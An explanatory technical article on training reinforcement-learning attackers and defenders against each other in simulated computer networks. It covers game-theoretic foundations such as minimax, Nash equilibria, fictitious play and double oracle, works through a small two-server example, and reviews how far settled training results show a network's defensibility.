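# Training attackers and defenders against each other with reinforcement learning, and what their settled behaviour shows about a system

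## The game between a learning attacker and a learning defender

Co-training places two learning programs with opposed aims in one simulated system, where both improve by trial and error at the same time. In computer security the system is usually a network. One program plays an intruder who spreads from machine to machine, and the other plays an operator who looks for the intruder and repairs the damage. Some researchers do this because they want a good defender. Others want to learn whether the network's layout would hold out against an attacker who adapts, and whether it would hold out better with one connection removed. Drawing conclusions about a network from a contest between two programs takes a little reinforcement learning and some game theory, most of which dates from between 1928 and 1953.

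### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, on the consequences of its own actions. At each step the agent observes its situation and takes an action, and the simulator returns a number called the reward. The training algorithm tries actions and makes the ones that led to more reward more likely, without anyone labelling the right action. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent observes.

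One example is CAGE Challenge 2, a benchmark for automated network defence. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026) describes its network of thirteen machines in three subnets. The attacker starts on an ordinary user's machine. It scans for other machines, exploits a vulnerable service, raises its privileges and moves on, until it reaches the operational server and can disrupt the service there. The defender can analyse files, plant decoy services, remove malicious processes or restore a machine to a known safe state. It loses points while the attacker controls machines, when the attacker disrupts the operational server, and each time it restores a machine, because restoring interrupts the people who use it. Neither side sees everything. The attacker sees only what its scans find,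 and the defender's monitoring misses one in twenty ordinary exploits.

A decoy that the defender plants now may pay off only much later, so the algorithm should not chase the next reward alone. It maximises the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.95, a reward fourteen steps away counts for about half as much as the same reward now. Littman pointed out in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) that one can also read $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues after the current move.

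### Two players in one system

With a single agent, the rules of the environment don't change, so there is always a deterministic policy that does at least as well as any other from every starting state. Adding a second learner removes this guarantee, because how well a defence works depends on the attacker's policy, which keeps changing as the attacker learns.

The standard model of a learning attacker facing a learning defender is the Markov game. It has a set of states (for a network, roughly which machines the attacker holds) and a set of actions for each player. The current state and the players' actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives a reward at every step. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) defined the model, which game theorists still call a stochastic game. Littman writes in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that his 1994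 paper introduced it to machine learning.

A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. Any other game is general-sum. The researcher determines which kind a game is by writing the reward functions, and the choice can change the play completely. In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) built a game on a five-machine network and at first gave the defender one point for each clean machine and the attacker one point for each compromised machine. These rewards did not cancel, since a machine that the defender had isolated or the attacker had destroyed earned neither side a point. Both agents settled on a configuration that gave each of them some reward, and then did nothing indefinitely. Hsain and Almuhammadi then switched to a zero-sum reward, so that no configuration could reward both agents. The defender now receives the number of clean machines minus the number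 of all others, divided by the total, and the attacker receives the negative of that. When four of the five machines are clean, the defender receives 0.6 per step and the attacker −0.6.

CAGE Challenge 2, as Potteiger and colleagues set it up, is nearly zero-sum. The attacker's reward mirrors the defender's penalties, except that the attacker gains nothing when the defender is penalized for restoring a machine.

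### Two servers and one guard

The remaining ideas are easiest to see in a game small enough to solve by hand. An attacker picks one of two servers to attack, and a defender picks one to guard, without either seeing the other's choice. The defender loses 3 points if server A is attacked unguarded, 1 point if server B is, and nothing if the attacked server is guarded. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses, so the game is zero-sum.

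| Defender's loss | Attacker hits A | Attacker hits B |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards A | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards B | 3 | 0 |

A best response is the policy that does best against one fixed opponent policy. If the defender always guards A, the attacker's best response is to hit B. If the attacker always hits B, the defender's best response is to guard B. The attacker then does best by hitting A, and the defender then does best by guarding A. This returns them to where they started, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

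Stability needs chance. Say the defender guards A with probability $p$. An attack on A succeeds when the guard is at B, so it costs the defender $3(1-p)$ on average. An attack on B succeeds when the guard is at A, and costs $p$. A well-informed attacker takes whichever is larger, so the defender should make the larger of the two as small as possible. The cost of an attack on A falls as $p$ grows and the cost of an attack on B rises, which puts the best point where they cross:

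$$3(1-p) = p, \qquad p = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

The expected loss there is 3/4, wherever the attacker strikes.

The attacker can do the same calculation for the probability $q$ that it attacks A. If the defender guards A, only attacks on B get through and the expected loss is $1-q$; if the defender guards B, the expected loss is $3q$. The attacker wants the smaller of these to be as large as possible, so it sets $1-q = 3q$. This gives $q = 1/4$ and the same expected loss of 3/4.

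This pair of policies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, introduced the idea for any number of players and proved that an equilibrium exists if the players may randomise over finitely many strategies. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gave a cleaner proof and a test that fits the calculation above. In an equilibrium, a player uses an action only if no other action would do better against the opponents' policies, so a player who mixes two actions must be indifferent between them. This is why the attacker targets A, the more valuable server, only one time in four. Its mix has to leave the defender indifferent about which server to guard, and because A is worth three times as much as the other server, a few attacks on A are enough. Against this attacker, the defender therefore loses 3/4 on average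 whatever it does.

Both calculations had to give 3/4. If the players could not randomise, a defender who had to announce its choice would guard A and lose 1 to an attack on B, while an attacker who had to announce its choice would get 0, because the defender would guard that target. This leaves a gap between 0 and 1, and the player who moves second has the advantage. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that randomising always closes the gap in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The most the attacker can guarantee itself then equals the least the defender can limit it to. This number is the value of the game, here 3/4.

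The theorem also applies to games with many moves. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) describes how von Neumann defined a strategy as a complete plan, with a decision for every situation that could arise. Each player then makes a single choice of plan, so we could in principle write a long game as a far larger version of the table above.

Now change the network. Suppose the owner moves most of the sensitive data off server A, so that losing it costs 1 instead of 3. The defender's equation becomes $1-p = p$, each player picks each server half the time, and the value falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Nobody became more skilful. Both players were playing as well as possible before, and they still are. What changed is the thing they were fighting over. For losses $a$ and $b$ in general, the same steps give

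$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad q = \frac{b}{a+b}, \qquad \text{value} = \frac{ab}{a+b}.$$

By this formula, raising A's worth from 3 to 30 would raise the value of the game only to about 0.97. The value cannot exceed 1 however much A is worth, because the defender can always guard A and lose at most B, which is worth 1.

In this sense the value of 3/4 describes the system rather than the players. It depends only on the two servers and the rules, and no defender can get below it against an attacker who plays its equilibrium policy. If a defender tosses a fair coin to decide where to stand, a best-responding attacker hits A every time and takes 3/2 per attack on average, twice the value. That higher figure depends on the coin toss, and a better defender would bring it down.

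Markov games with many states have values too. Shapley's conditions, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry gives them, are finitely many states and actions and some chance at every step that the game ends, the same role that the discount factor plays above. Every two-player zero-sum game of this kind has a value, and each side has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Littman writes the value $V(s)$ of a state $s$, from the side of the player who collects the reward $R$, as

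$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,o),$$

$$Q(s,a,o) = R(s,a,o) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,o,s')\, V(s').$$

Here $a$ is the player's action, $o$ is the opponent's, $\pi$ is the probabilities with which the player picks its actions in that state, and $T$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$. The formula treats each state as a small table game like the one with the servers. Each entry in the table is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Solving the table gives the state's value, which is then used to fill in the tables of other states. The two-server game, played repeatedly with a discount factor of 0.95, is a Markov game with one state, and its total discounted loss is $0.75/(1-0.95) = 15$.

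Random policies matter only when the players move at the same time. If they take turns and see each other's moves, some policy without randomness is optimal. The players in Hsain and Almuhammadi's network game take turns in this way.

Much of this does not hold for general-sum games. Equilibria still exist. According to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Fink extended Shapley's existence result to general-sum games with many players. But Nash noted in 1950 that while all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, this need not be true of other games. In an example from Nash's 1951 paper, two players each have two strategies, and each player receives 1 if both choose their first strategy and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the first is an equilibrium that gives each player 1. Both choosing the second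 is also an equilibrium, since neither can gain by switching alone, but it gives each player 0, so the game has no single value.

### Why train both sides

Training the defender against one hand-written attacker would be simpler, but a defender trained this way learns to counter only that attacker. In the two-server game, a defender that meets only attacks on A learns always to guard A, and its loss in training drops to zero, below the game's value of 3/4. If the attacker then switches to B, the defender loses 1 every time. A defender that meets only attacks on B learns to leave A open, and loses 3 whenever an attacker chooses A.

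Littman ran an early experiment of this sort with a toy version of soccer on a four-by-five grid. Two players move at the same time, and one has the ball. One agent trained for a million steps against an opponent that moved at random. It then won 99.4% of its games against that opponent and 26.1% against a simple hand-written player. Littman then froze the agent's policy and trained a new challenger to beat it, and the agent won none of its games against that challenger.

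The same experiment shows that training against a second learner is not enough on its own. Littman also trained two copies of this agent against each other. The resulting policy won 76.3% of its games against the hand-written player (by luck, in Littman's judgement) and still 0% against its own challenger. The agents used ordinary Q-learning, which looks for policies without randomness, and in this game a defender can block every predictable attack. Agents that trained against each other with a rule built for the worst case won 37.5% against their challenger, compared with the 50% that perfect play would have won.

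Three decades later, researchers in network defence make the same argument against fixed opponents. Defenders for CAGE Challenge 2 usually train against two scripted attackers. One heads for the operational server by the most direct route it can find, and the other takes over every machine in a subnet before moving to the next. Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that this training can produce brittle defenders, and suggest letting attacker and defender evolve together. Potteiger and colleagues take up their argument.

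Co-training also appeals to researchers who want to understand the network more than to build a good defender. Two learners are at an equilibrium when neither could do better by changing only its own policy. In a zero-sum game, the payoff at equilibrium is the game's value, which is a property of the system. If training reached that point, the researcher could read the value off the final payoff without having to solve the game separately.

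### From flat curves to a defensible network

Hsain and Almuhammadi recently published a study that reads settled behaviour in this way. They trained the agents ten times on each version of a network, using a different seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) each time. Each run lasted 3,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and they recorded the average share of clean machines over the last 200 episodes, by which time they took the agents' behaviour to have converged. On the original layout, the defender kept 53.9% of the machines clean. Removing a single forgotten VPN link that had let the attacker bypass the web server raised the figure to 80.7%. Connecting nearly everything to everything lowered it to 22.7%.

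The ten runs agreed closely, and the 95% confidence interval was less than three percentage points wide for every version. In the first version of their paper, Hsain and Almuhammadi say this agreement supports treating the share of clean machines as "a property of the topology-specification pair", meaning the network and the rules of the game, rather than as a score for the agents. They use "equilibrium" descriptively and do not claim to have proved that the agents reached one.

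Defensibility, in the sense that matters to a network's owner, is how well the best available defence can protect the system against a stated class of attackers. The evidence from training is a set of curves that have levelled off. Suppose someone trains an attacker and a defender together on the two servers, sees the average loss settle at 0.75, and reports this as a fact about the real servers. That inference relies on five premises.

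1. The policies have settled. The probabilities with which each agent picks its actions have stopped changing, along with the average loss on the researcher's plot.

2. The settled policies are near an equilibrium. Neither agent could gain much by switching to a best response. On the two servers, the defender guards A about three times in four and the attacker hits it about one time in four.

3. The equilibrium payoff measures the defensibility that one cares about. An average loss of 3/4 per attack is what the owner wants to know, as opposed to, say, the chance that an attack costs them server A. (At the equilibrium that chance is 1/16: the attacker must pick A and the guard must be at B, each of which happens a quarter of the time.)

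4. Retraining would give the same result. Another seed, with everything else unchanged, would lead to a curve that flattens at about the same height.

5. The modelled game resembles the real system. Real attackers have roughly the options that the simulated attacker has, a real guard stops what the simulated guard stops, and the losses of 3 and 1 are in proportion to what the owner would actually lose.

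## How the two sides are trained together

Whether two agents settle, and whether they settle near an equilibrium, depends on how they were trained. Every scheme trains each agent against some version of its opponent, which may be the current one, a frozen copy, a mixture of past copies, or a worst case computed from a table. Some of these choices come with a proof that training approaches an equilibrium. But network simulators usually don't fully meet the proofs' assumptions, and several of the proofs don't cover the policy an agent has when training stops.

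### Both sides learn at once

The simplest scheme trains the attacker and the defender with separate copies of a single-agent algorithm. The two play an episode, each updates its own policy from its own rewards as if the opponent were part of the environment, and they play again. Researchers call this independent learning, or self-play when an agent plays against itself. A common algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes actions that did better than expected more likely and limits how much the policy changes in one update.

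Very few theoretical guarantees apply when both sides learn at once, because the convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms need an environment that stays the same. According to *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025), algorithms that adjust action probabilities directly, as PPO does, generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in such games unless something restrains them. Littman warned in 1994 that two Q-learners can also "lock up", each playing as well as it has learned to against the other, so that both stop learning too early. This would look just like convergence on a plot.

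An early experiment in network defence shows how easily joint training can produce misleading results. Microsoft's simulator CyberBattleSim originally trained only attackers. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) added a defender that learns and trained both sides together for 300,000 steps on a network of ten machines. The defender received the negative of the attacker's reward, plus a penalty of 5,000 points whenever it let the network's availability drop below 60%. In the first version, dropping below 60% also ended the episode.

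The trained attacker then scored 6 points per episode against the trained defender, which looks like a superb defence. But it also scored 6 on a network with no defender at all, where an attacker trained alone scored 320. Early in training the clumsy defender had kept breaking its availability limit. Each breach sent the attacker back to the start, so it never got far enough to learn how to attack. When Kunz and colleagues let episodes continue after a breach, the attacker scored 96 against the defender and 310 without one. (A later table in the same paper gives 118 for what looks like the same undefended test, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.)

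### One side frozen at a time

In alternating training, the researcher freezes the defender and trains the attacker until it stops improving, then freezes the attacker and trains the defender, and so on. Because the opponent stays fixed during each stage, the learner faces a single-agent problem, and a good algorithm with enough time should get close to a best response. But a series of best responses may never settle into a stable pair of strategies.

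In the two-server example, the best responses cycle. If the defender starts by guarding A, the loss per attack is 1 after the attacker's first stage, 0 after the defender's first, 3 after the attacker's second, and 0 again when the defender returns to A. The measured loss therefore depends on when the researcher stops training, and it never equals the game's value of 3/4.

Averaging over the cycle doesn't help either, because the defender spends half of its stages at each server, which is no better than the coin toss that loses 3/2 per attack.

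### Minimax Q-learning

Littman's 1994 algorithm, minimax Q-learning, takes a different route: the agent learns the game's payoffs and works out a safe policy from them. It keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a,o)$ for every state $s$, own action $a$ and opponent's action $o$. After a move that brings reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

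The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the old estimate the new experience replaces, and it shrinks as training goes on. The agent then uses linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, to solve the max-min formula given earlier for the table at state $s$. This yields a new $V(s)$ and a new policy for that state. Ordinary Q-learning has no entry for the opponent's action and picks the action with the highest estimated value.

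In the two-server example, if each attack is treated as a separate game, the defender's table comes to contain the rewards 0, −1, −3 and 0. Solving it gives a policy of guarding A three times in four. The result is the same whether the attacker preferred A or B during training, as long as every combination keeps occurring. The method's guarantee therefore applies to the latest policy, with no need to average over training.

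Littman expected that, given unlimited training, an agent trained this way would play the same whatever opponent it had trained against. After a million steps of his soccer game, played on a grid of only twenty squares, the agent trained against random moves won 48.1% of its games against a hand-written player, while the one trained against a copy of itself won 53.7%. He took the difference as a sign that the algorithm had not yet converged.

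In a turn-based game, where randomness is unnecessary, the linear program drops out:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\min_{o} Q(s,a,o)$$

Hsain and Almuhammadi use a variant of this in which each agent has its own table, and the algorithm reads from the other agent's table when it looks ahead. The tables distinguish positions only by the state of the network, but the legal moves also depend on what each side has done so far. Two positions with different legal moves can therefore share an entry, whereas the standard proofs for learning with tables assume that each entry stands for one position.

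The method can't be used in its original form in most network games. Its table needs a row for every state, and the agent has to see both the state and the opponent's move to know which entry to update. A defender in CAGE Challenge 2 sees an incomplete set of alerts and doesn't see the attacker's action.

### Fictitious play

George Brown published fictitious play in 1951 as a way to compute equilibria. In every round, each player acts as if the opponent will draw its next move at random from the record of all its past moves, and plays the best response.

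Suppose the defender opens by guarding A and the attacker by hitting B.

| Round | Defender guards | Attacker hits | A guarded so far | A hit so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| 2 | B | B | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 3 | B | A | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | A | A | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

By round 4 the defender has seen one attack on A and two on B. It would have lost 2 by guarding A throughout and 3 by guarding B, so it guards A. The defender then stays at A, but the attacker keeps hitting A until round 9 (if a player who is indifferent repeats its last move). The attacker is responding to the defender's whole record, and it takes that long for the rounds spent guarding A to outweigh the early rounds when A was unguarded.

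The two sides never stop switching moves, but the proportions in their records settle. After 100 rounds the defender has guarded A 86 times and the attacker has hit it 27 times. After 1,000 rounds the counts are 760 and 281, close to the equilibrium proportions of three quarters and one quarter. An attacker who best-responds to the defender's record would gain an average of 0.86 per attack after 100 rounds and 0.76 after 1,000. A defender who best-responds to the attacker's record would lose an average of 0.73 and 0.72 at the same points. The game's value of 0.75 lies between the attacker's and defender's figures both times, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.04.

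Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that this happens in every two-player zero-sum table game. How fast it happens remained an open question for seventy years. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) covers the history. Robinson's argument shows that after $t$ rounds the gap shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$, where $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of actions. With two actions each, this is $t^{-1/2}$, so ten times as many rounds cut the gap to about a third, as they did above. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the $t^{-1/2}$ rate holds for games of any size.

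*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) constructs a game with ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy and colleagues then showed that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero. For every whole number $k$ from 2 upward, they construct a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player and a gap that shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$. In the game for $k=8$, which has 76 actions per player, halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. They designed these games to be slow, so the result doesn't predict the speed for any particular network, but it does mean that nobody can guarantee a reasonable speed without knowing something about the game.

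In a game with many moves, each round of fictitious play requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem to find a best response to the opponent's average policy. Rudolph and colleagues define following the average policy as picking one of the player's past policies at random at the start of an episode and using it until the end. Picking again at every step would produce different behaviour.

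Robinson's theorem covers only zero-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum variation on rock-paper-scissors in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) treats this result as an early sign of how much harder non-zero-sum games are than zero-sum ones.

### Double oracle and its neural descendant

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle algorithm in 2003. Each player keeps a list of policies. The algorithm fills in a table with the result of every policy on one list against every policy on the other, and solves this restricted game for its equilibrium. It then finds each player's best response, among all possible policies, to the opponent's equilibrium mix and adds it to that player's list. The algorithm stops when neither player can do better by switching to a new policy, because the restricted game's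 equilibrium is then also an equilibrium of the full game.

With the same opening as before, the two-server game takes three rounds:

1. The defender's list holds only "guard A" and the attacker's only "hit B". The restricted game has a value of 1. The defender's best response is to guard B, which goes on its list. The attacker already has its best response.
2. The defender now has both choices and the attacker still has one. At equilibrium the defender guards B, for a value of 0. The attacker's best response is to hit A, which goes on its list.
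3. Both lists are complete. The equilibrium is the familiar mix with a value of 3/4, and no best response improves on it.

Double oracle found in three rounds what fictitious play was still approaching after a thousand, but only because its table ended up containing the whole game. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game, so a small part of the table may not be enough for larger games. For games with several states in which the players see only part of what is going on, the usual description of network defence, this result holds however the algorithm chooses between equally good options.

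The guarantee applies to the equilibrium mix over the list. The newest policy on a list can perform very badly on its own, as in the example, where the attacker's newest policy is to hit A every time.

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which extend the idea to games too large for exact calculation. Deep reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response, and simulated episodes estimate the entries of the table. The researcher can also choose the rule that sets the mix of opponents for the next round of training, and changing this rule reproduces most of the schemes so far. Training against only the newest opponent gives alternating best response, training against all past opponents equally often gives fictitious play, and training against the restricted game's equilibrium gives double oracle.

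Progress in training can take a round to show in the value of the restricted game, as in the capture-the-flag experiment in *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026). The algorithm first found a defence against an attacker that takes evasive routes, which cut that attacker's captures from one to zero. The attacker's side then added a simple shortest-path attack, which the new defence did not stop. At the start of the second round, the value was therefore one capture, the same as before training began.

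### What survives neural networks

Robinson's theorem and the double oracle guarantee both assume exact best responses, but a neural network trained by trial and error gives an approximate one at best. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) points out that the network may get stuck on a mediocre policy or be unable to represent the best one. This is a particular problem for double oracle, which stops when neither side finds an improvement. If training misses an existing improvement, the run ends early and appears to have reached an equilibrium.

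Hidden information is less of a problem for these two methods. Their proofs still hold if a policy can depend on everything the agent has seen and done so far, and if the best responses are exact. In practice, the number of possible histories grows so quickly that computing exact best responses is impractical.

Rudolph and colleagues note that neither fictitious play nor double oracle guarantees anything about the latest policy that training produces. The same is true of counterfactual regret minimization, the standard method for solving games like poker, which adjusts the choice in every situation according to how much better the alternatives would have done. To use the policy that the theory covers, a researcher has to store all the old policies and draw from them, or train a model to approximate their average. Neural fictitious self-play (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) takes the second approach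 and gives each agent two networks, one that learns a best response and one that learns to imitate the agent's past best responses.

A newer family of methods aims for a latest policy that converges. Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota and colleagues published in 2023, updates a policy $\pi_t$ by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi}[q(A)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

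Here $q(A)$ is the estimated return of action $A$, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The middle term pulls the policy toward a fixed "magnet" $\rho$, often the policy that picks all actions with equal probability. The strength of the pull is $\alpha$, which is no longer a learning rate. The last term limits the size of each step, and a larger $\eta$ allows larger steps.

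The pull damps the cycling, but it also moves the point where the policies come to rest. In the two-server example, with a magnet that picks each server half the time and $\alpha = 1$, the formula leaves both policies unchanged when the defender guards A 74% of the time and the attacker attacks it 51% of the time. The attacker's share is 25% at the game's equilibrium and 28% with $\alpha = 0.1$. The shift barely changes the average loss, which is 0.76 at $\alpha = 1$, compared with the game's value of 0.75.

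PPO similarly takes small steps and includes a bonus for staying random. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that researchers had dismissed it for adversarial games because of poor tuning. They compared seven algorithms on five board and dice games with hidden information, all small enough to calculate exactly how much a best-responding opponent could gain. Over 7,000 training runs of ten million steps each, PPO and two similar methods (magnetic mirror descent among them) matched or beat neural fictitious self-play, PSRO and a neural version of counterfactual regret minimization. In one game, several configurations of PSRO found an equilibrium with some random seeds but not others.

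The methods with the best-known guarantees therefore did worse than methods that, in their usual form, have none. Like Rudolph and colleagues, I would not draw conclusions about PSRO in general from this. They tested the original version, which has dozens of variants, and four of the five games are similar. In preliminary experiments, all the algorithms were still improving after ten million steps. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a run ended near an equilibrium just because it used a game-theoretic algorithm.

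### PSRO in a takeover game

*PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025) applied PSRO to a security game. Its simulator extends FlipIt, in which two players compete for control of a resource, such as a server or a password, without being told when the other has taken it. In each step, a player can sleep, check who owns the resource, or flip it to take ownership. Sleeping deducts nothing, checking deducts 1 point, and flipping deducts 2. The owner earns 1 point per step. A game lasts 100 steps, and the defender starts as the owner.

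Flip-PSRO trains a defender with PPO against a pool of attackers. In the main experiments, the pool is fixed at five scripted attackers, although the abstract is about unknown and potentially adaptive opponents. One attacker flips every fourth step, for example, and another checks regularly and flips back after a loss. After each of 200 rounds, some versions of the method shift training toward the attackers that the defender still struggles against.

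| Defender | Average reward, five training attackers | Average reward, seven new variants |
|---|---|---|
| Best scripted defender | 13.8 | not reported |
| Trained against one attacker after another | 23.2 | 14.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, all attackers equally often | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| Flip-PSRO, a win is holding the resource over 50% of the time | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Flip-PSRO, a win is holding it over 70% of the time | 27.4 | 20.1 |
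| Separate specialist for each attacker | 40.0 | not reported |

Training against a mixture of attackers clearly beat training against one after another, and the advantage was larger on attackers the defender had not trained against. But these new attackers are the old scripts with different timings. Most of the training scripts run on a cycle of four steps, and the defenders generally did better against new cycles of eight or sixteen steps than against cycles of six. The defender trained on equal shares earned 55.1 against an attacker that flips every eighth step and 14.8 against one that flips every sixth. It seems to have learned, to some extent, the timing of the attackers it trained against.

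In one further test, Cadet and colleagues added earlier versions of the trained agent to the pool, and the agent's results against the scripted attackers got worse. The agent had learned early on to check constantly and flip back after every loss, and two copies of it reached a stalemate in which both kept checking and flipping. The penalty for checking was only 0.1 points in this test, a tenth of the penalty in the main experiments, which makes that strategy much more attractive.

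The training isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Both players incur penalties for their actions, so the game isn't zero-sum, and Cadet and colleagues leave convergence to future work.

### Populations that evolve together

An agent can also train against many opponents without game theory. Czempin and Gleave trained one agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting points, alternately training each side while the other was frozen. In a simple game of laser tag, with 20 to 80 opponents, larger populations generally made the agent harder for a newly trained adversary to beat. In a second game, using more than two opponents brought no significant gain. Using $n$ opponents multiplies the amount of training by $n+1$.

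Coevolutionary algorithms keep a population on both sides and replace gradual learning by selection. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, write the scheme as

$$P_A^{t+1} = U_A(P_A^t; P_D^t), \qquad P_D^{t+1} = U_D(P_D^t; P_A^t),$$

where $P_A^t$ and $P_D^t$ are the attackers and defenders of generation $t$. The update $U$ scores each candidate against the current opponents, keeps the better ones, and fills the next generation with altered and recombined copies. A score is therefore relative to whoever happens to be in the other population. The best defender can survive unchanged into the next generation and still score lower there.

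An older study, *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Environment to Minimize Learner's Achievable Reward* (Goel, Neumann and colleagues, 2023), used evolution only on the defender's side, to change the network itself. It worked on Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and access rights in Windows networks. A defensive plan is a choice of five access rights to revoke before the attack. The study trained an attacker with PPO against twenty plans at once, and at regular intervals an evolutionary algorithm replaced the plans that the attacker beat easily. On synthetic networks with 1,000 computers, the attacker reached the administrator's account in 41% of attempts against the best evolved plan, compared with 51% against a plan whose five rights were chosen greedily, one by one.

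In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025), Hemberg, Liu and colleagues asked what changes when both sides evolve. They used CAGE Challenge 4, a larger successor to the benchmark described earlier, with teams of five defending agents and six attackers. Each population had ten members, and every attacker met every defender in each generation. Evolution ran for at least twenty generations in each of six independent trials. The controllers were either tables of action probabilities for each situation or short Python programs. In some runs, a language model rewrote the programs in place of random mutation.

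With every combination, attackers and defenders both scored lower under coevolution than when each evolved alone against a fixed, scripted opponent, and their scores fluctuated more. Both could score lower because each side is compared with a separate experiment in which its opponent did not adapt.

The scripted attacker was so weak that some defenders in the first, random generation already had a perfect score of 0, so a high score against it is little evidence that a defender is good. The results therefore don't show that coevolution produces worse defenders. Finding out which defenders are better would require testing both kinds against attackers that neither had faced, and Hemberg and colleagues list the lack of such a test among the study's limitations.

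## What it means for training to have settled

When researchers say that co-training has converged, they may mean any of four things: the reward curves are flat, the policies have stopped changing, the average of all past policies has stopped changing, or the policies are at an equilibrium. Researchers can read the value of a game off a training run only if the policies are at an equilibrium, but a plot of rewards can only show that the curves are flat.

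The two-server game has a counterexample to each shortcut. The first shortcut is to check whether the policies have stopped changing. If the defender always guards A and the attacker always hits A, every attack fails. The attacker would gain 1 by hitting B, so these policies are not an equilibrium. But an attacker that has stopped trying other actions never finds this out, and many algorithms change an action's probability in proportion to the probability itself, so a probability of zero stays at zero. The two policies therefore never change. A researcher can also stop any pair of policies from changing by making the learning rate small enough.

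A stable average doesn't show that training has settled. In alternating training, the average of the defender's past policies converges to a 50/50 choice, which is far from the equilibrium. Rewards can also stay flat at exactly their equilibrium value while both policies keep changing.

### Circling the equilibrium

Let $p$ be the probability that the defender guards A and $q$ the probability that the attacker hits it. Guarding A saves the defender $4q-1$ per attack compared with guarding B, and hitting A earns the attacker $3-4p$ more than hitting B. Suppose both agents learn smoothly, each shifting probability toward whichever action is currently better:

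$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(4q-1), \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = q(1-q)(3-4p).$$

Nothing moves at the equilibrium, where $p = 3/4$ and $q = 1/4$. But agents that start elsewhere, with both options still in play, never get there. Under these equations the quantity

$$p^3(1-p)\,q\,(1-q)^3$$

stays constant, and it is larger at the equilibrium (about 0.011) than anywhere else. Two agents that start with coin tosses have a value of 1/256, or about 0.004, and keep it. They travel around the equilibrium on a closed loop:

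| Point on the loop | Defender guards A | Attacker hits A | Loss per attack | Loss to a best-responding attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Attacker keenest on A | 75% | 61% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Defender keenest on A | 96% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Attacker least keen on A | 75% | 4% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Defender least keen on A | 39% | 25% | 0.75 | 1.82 |

After the last row, the agents return to the start. The loss varies between about 0.58 and 1.00 during each cycle and averages exactly 0.75. A moving average over many cycles is therefore a flat line at the value of the game, but it doesn't measure how well the final defender performs. If training stops at the last row, that defender loses 1.82 per attack to an attacker who studies it.

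Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied a large family of learning rules in which each player picks the mix of actions that maximises its total payoff so far, minus a penalty that stops it from committing too early. They proved that play from almost every starting point comes back arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often. This holds in every two-player zero-sum table game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions.

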